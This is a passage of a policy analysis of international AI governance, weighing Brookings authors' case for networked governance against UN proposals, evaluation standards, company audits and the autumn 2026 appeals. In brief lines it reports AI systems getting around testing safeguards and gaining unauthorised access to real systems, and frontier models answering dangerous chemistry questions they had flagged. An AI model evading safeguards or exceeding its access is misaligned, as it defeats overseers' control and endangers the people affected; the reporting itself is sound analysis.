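Tabassi thinks the main gap is between the general principles governments have agreed on, such as trust and safety, and the technical research on model behavior at laboratories and universities. In the February 2026 Brookings podcast, she said the "middle layers", the standards for testing, reporting and everyday use, were still underdeveloped. She called this the "implementation gap".

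Such standards could also make the network of institutes more useful. Tabassi said that if countries agreed on test methods, and perhaps on certification, one country could accept a system that another had tested. Most enforcement is now national, but a company may build a system in one country and sell it in many others.

Agents make evaluation harder. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts held at Brookings in October 2025. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so a single accuracy score is a poor measure of its reliability. It may do well on a test because similar questions were in its training data, or because its developer tuned it for that test. The participants wanted trials under realistic conditions and continued monitoring after release, both of which are expensive. They doubted that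 grants alone could support independent evaluators.

The institutes have started to fill the gap. In February 2026 the international network published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which came out of a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. The list covers how to measure a model's capabilities but does not supply the thresholds that Meltzer and Triolo wanted.

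In October 2026, twenty months after it began, the American centre's partnership with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, or standardised test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's 600 chemistry questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The company keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

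A month later the centre released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they could already do. The RAND study had tried to measure this in 2024. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Companies may need such standards soon, because some of them have promised to hire auditors. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines:

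| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors' independence is also a problem. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the government also does evaluations, but an auditor hired under the accord would be an assessor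 chosen by the company. MacCarthy had wanted a public agency to do the testing partly so that the companies would not decide what counts as trustworthy.

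## Did they want the United Nations to govern AI?

No. Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff wanted the UN to bring countries together and to help poorer ones gain access to AI. They thought many separate forums should deal with risks, standards and rules, an arrangement they call distributed governance. UN members have not created a central authority for AI, and most cooperation still happens roughly as the four authors described. But in September 2026 several governments that take part in the authors' discussions asked the UN to consider a new international institution.

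### Four pieces in twelve months

The UN advisory body concluded in its interim report that "a global governance framework is needed", but it did not recommend a particular model. It listed seven functions for "an institution or network of institutions", from scientific consensus among experts to compliance and accountability.

Kerry and colleagues wrote a friendly reply in February 2024, quoting with approval the body's own wish for an "agile, networked, flexible" approach. They argued that no existing initiative could manage AI alone, so the existing ones should work in parallel. They did not want a single governing body to be the goal "within the foreseeable future". They suggested smaller steps, such as internationally expanding an American pilot project that gives data and computing power to researchers outside the big companies.

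Kerry was much harsher in August, after a draft of the final report leaked. He thought it would turn the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, into a "superstructure" over work that others were already doing. He objected to a policy forum of member states that would set the framework for global cooperation, and to a global fund that would pay for safety and governance tools as well as access. He also disliked a proposed standards exchange, because it would evaluate technical standards as well as collect them. He wrote that a UN office for AI might make sense if it helped others and did not make policy.

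The advisory body had declined in the same draft to recommend an international governmental body for AI. Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were the ones who had called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kerry's dispute with the advisory body was therefore narrower. He thought its softer proposals sounded like setting global rules, and that it had not shown what work on risk was not being done.

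Three weeks later, in his Brookings commentary, Wyckoff used the Global Partnership on AI as a warning. Canada had proposed the partnership as an equivalent of the UN's climate panel, and it began in 2020 with 15 members. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran all its substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. The founders had told members to expect small or voluntary contributions, which left the budget uncertain and led to frequent staff turnover. Its experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that and the experts would supply practical tools.

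Wyckoff advised the UN to convene existing groups and reuse an existing body instead of building a new one. He estimated that a new body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That sum is a weak reason not to build one, since Congress gave the American institute alone up to $10 million for 2026. The partnership began in the G7, outside the UN, so its troubles show that new international bodies are hard to set up, but not that the UN would do it worse than anyone else. Wyckoff's preferred solution, a merger with the OECD's work on AI, favoured the organisation where he used to work.

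The fullest version of the argument came in February 2025, when Kerry and colleagues proposed a "network of networks" modelled on the internet.

### Speed and the nuclear comparison

In the 2025 paper, the four authors argue that AI changes too fast for a central body. Developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it, and other people can change its abilities later with further training. Governments therefore need to revise their approach often, and the authors think small coalitions do this better than a large bureaucracy.

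The dates support them on speed. The G7 adopted its Hiroshima code of conduct less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, while the UN took almost three years from appointing its advisory body to holding its first Global Dialogue. But writing a voluntary code is much easier than agreeing on limits, and the smaller forums have also been slow to agree on limits, as the missed target for shared risk thresholds shows.

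In their 2024 reply, the authors also said that setting up bodies like the IAEA "was the work of decades". Nuclear inspections did take decades to set up, but the agency itself opened in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. If a similar system for AI would take decades, that is a reason to start early.

The 2025 paper contains a better argument against the comparison. Unlike nuclear energy, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every part of the economy, so one agency could hardly supervise all of it. But an agency could supervise only frontier models. These would be easier to inspect because, as the paper notes, few countries and companies could afford to develop them, at least up to the end of 2024.

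### 193 countries, and the 118 left out

Kerry thought a body of 193 countries with "such widely differing interests" could not be agile. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, came close to agreeing in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she told an audience in Geneva agreement among the 193 was "almost impossible".

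Yet UN members have agreed on AI several times. All of them helped adopt UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, and the United States and China supported each other's General Assembly resolutions in 2024. None of these texts set binding limits on AI developers, so they show that universal agreement is possible mainly when it requires little of anyone.

The advisory body responded to people who prefer smaller groups by counting which countries belong to them. It looked at seven major governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none.

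Kerry replied that the countries where AI is most advanced most urgently need to act and have the resources to do so. He added that the count missed indirect participation, such as African Union leaders' attendance at G7 summits. Guests at those summits, however, do not vote on what the G7 adopts. He also named 19 countries from the Global South that had joined at least one of four groups: the OECD, the Global Partnership, the supporters of the Hiroshima code or the signatories at Bletchley Park. Even if the advisory body had wrongly counted all 19 among the 118, 99 countries would still be left out.

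Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he argues that the countries outside value the UN because it is the only forum where every country can take part. Without it, he says, "exclusive multilateral clubs" would go on making the rules. He compares this with international tax, where UN members are pursuing a new convention because many developing countries consider the OECD's agreement unfair. The example is awkward for Kerry and Wyckoff, who cite the OECD as a forum that works, because an OECD agreement may be quick and competent and still fail to last if the countries it affects had no part in writing it.

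The Brookings authors partly accept this. In 2025 they wrote that the G7 must extend its work to more governments to gain legitimacy, and that poorer countries need better access to the organisations that write technical standards. But they want a small group to start the work and others to join later, while Oweke's countries want to be included from the start.

### How the Hiroshima code spread

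The authors' main example of a network at work is the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It passed through several forums in about two years:

1. In 2023 Japan, which held the G7 presidency, launched the Hiroshima Process on generative AI. The United States and the EU separately agreed to develop a code of conduct through their joint trade and technology council.
2. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from the leading developers.
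3. The G7 used those commitments as the basis for its principles and code, which it adopted in late 2023.
4. In May 2024 a Friends Group of supporting governments formed around the code.
5. The OECD then developed a system through which companies report how they apply it.

The Brookings pieces give different sizes for the Friends Group. Kerry and Wyckoff each wrote 53 in 2024. The 2025 paper gives 49 governments "beyond the G7" in one place and 56 in another. Those two figures would agree if the 56 included the seven G7 members, but one may instead be older, since the group was growing.

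By any of these counts, the code reached about 50 governments without a treaty or a new organisation. This is good evidence that a network can spread a text quickly, but weaker evidence that it governs anything, because the code is voluntary and joining the Friends Group does not bind a government's companies. Most of the Friends also endorsed a code that others had written.

### What if the United States leaves?

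Kerry and colleagues say a network has no single point of failure. If one forum stalls, governments can use another, and some forums will succeed where others fail. They treat the duplication among forums as a series of natural experiments.

But some members of a network matter far more than others. American officials took part in the first three steps of the Hiroshima code, and the White House dealt directly with the companies. The authors cite an estimate that puts American investment in AI at $763 billion, nearly eight times China's $97 billion. If Washington stops cooperating, other governments can keep meeting, but they lose their easiest way to reach most of the leading developers.

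Wyckoff's history of the Global Partnership gives the authors a partial reply. The other G7 members kept the project going while the first Trump administration stayed out. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the partnership and to build a coalition that would isolate China. But the other members had to accept a new name, because the administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

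A UN body would have the same problem. The United States could refuse to fund it or follow its decisions, and the second Trump administration says it rejects global governance of AI altogether. The loss of a main hub is therefore a good reason not to expect too much from a network, but it is not a good argument for a central agency.

### Is the internet a good model?

Several organisations of engineers, companies and other interested groups maintain the internet's technical rules with little government involvement. Kerry and colleagues think this proves that such groups can organise themselves internationally for a long time.

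They also cite Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows with the square of its number of connection points. Ten forums have 45 possible links between pairs, and 20 have 190. The authors expect information about AI risks to spread faster as links multiply. However, two sets of rules can conflict at every link, and a small country cannot send experts to 20 forums. Wyckoff concedes that overlapping forums "may introduce some incoherence".

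A deeper flaw in the analogy is that a developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model, and may save money by doing so. Everyone has a reason to follow the internet's protocols, because a computer that ignores them cannot connect. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions than internet addresses do and so needs more government involvement. They also admit that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy later, which is a discouraging precedent for a technology with serious risks.

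Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards, told the Geneva meeting that in the current arrangement "the fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't". The middleware is the layer that would let systems from different countries work together. Tabassi's "implementation gap" is much the same complaint.

### The climate panel and the science of AI

People who want a global body for AI often use the IPCC, the UN panel that reviews climate research for governments, as a model. Kerry thought it was a poor model. He wrote that climate scientists all over the world can use a huge store of weather observations, while a relatively small group of experts has most of the knowledge about AI.

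The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, contains evidence for both sides. Bengio and his fellow experts wrote in January 2025 that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". This supports Kerry's claim that knowledge is limited. But the experts could still assess what researchers did and did not know, which is also the climate panel's job. Kerry himself listed an earlier version of their report among the achievements of the smaller forums. And if a few companies hold most of the information, other countries have a greater need for a shared assessment.

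The UN now has its own 40-member scientific panel. According to Stokel-Walker, its members warned shortly before the Geneva meetings in July 2026 that by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act. Kerry was right that the evidence is scarce, but he treated this as a sign that AI was "far from ripe for centralized governance". The panel's warning suggests that waiting for better evidence also has risks.

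### What UN members adopted

In the Global Digital Compact, UN members accepted some of the advisory body's ideas and weakened others, by Kerry and colleagues' account:

| Subject | What the advisory body proposed | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Scientific consensus led by experts | An international scientific panel |
| Policy | A forum where member states would align their approaches | Global dialogues on AI governance, held alongside other UN meetings |
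| Standards | A new UN body to coordinate standards | A call for existing standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity-building | Funding managed by the UN Secretariat | International partnerships and existing UN and other programmes |

This is close to what Kerry had wanted. Members agreed to study and discuss AI together, but gave the Secretariat neither the fund nor the role in standards. Kerry and colleagues attributed the refusal of the fund to competing views about the UN's role and to tension between the United States and China.

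At the AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week as the first Global Dialogue, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He expected "national frameworks applied globally" instead, along with company policies that apply to users wherever they live. In that future, powerful states and companies would set the rules, rather than the UN or a cooperative network.

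The four Brookings authors would give the UN one large job, helping poorer countries get computing power, data and skills. Kerry thought its broad membership gave it a decisive advantage there. The UN's record is a reason for some caution. It set up a commission in 2010 to expand broadband access, but a quarter of the world's population was still offline 15 years later, Stokel-Walker reports. The UN launched a similar commission for AI in Geneva. Its members included heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined.

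### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the Commission's president, who represent four of the seven governments in the Brookings and CEPS forum. These governments helped build the network that Kerry and colleagues admire, and they now doubt that it is enough. The leaders justified their appeal by noting that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

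The Paris Call of 9 November fits the network model much better. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories wrote that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to the premise of the 2024 Brookings reply. They cited the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork and wanted the existing network of institutes to help make test results comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

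The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. So a coalition could act without Washington, as the authors would expect, but this one covers only some of the leading developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. The text bears this out, since developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

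Five of the nine governments that signed the Paris Call had also signed the September appeal: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They evidently see a network and a central institution as compatible.

Guterres went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, urging countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested they begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

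Guterres's call is weak evidence against the network model, because he had wanted a central body since 2023. He has also moved closer to his critics' position. He said in Barbados that there is no single model for how countries should respond to AI risks, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report. He asked instead for comparable evaluations, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, all of which a network could provide.

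Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and host of the summit, said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Kerry had wanted the UN to concentrate on access and leave safety to others, but if Mottley is right, the UN cannot work on access properly without also doing some work on safety.

Britain turned instead to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the group. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The plan would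 use an existing forum and a national institute, much as Kerry and colleagues recommend. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but neither has agreed to the plan.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Guterres's deadline is November 2027. UN members are also due to review the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects them to do between October 2027 and August 2028. They could then start work on a legal agreement about AI, or close both the scientific panel and the dialogue.
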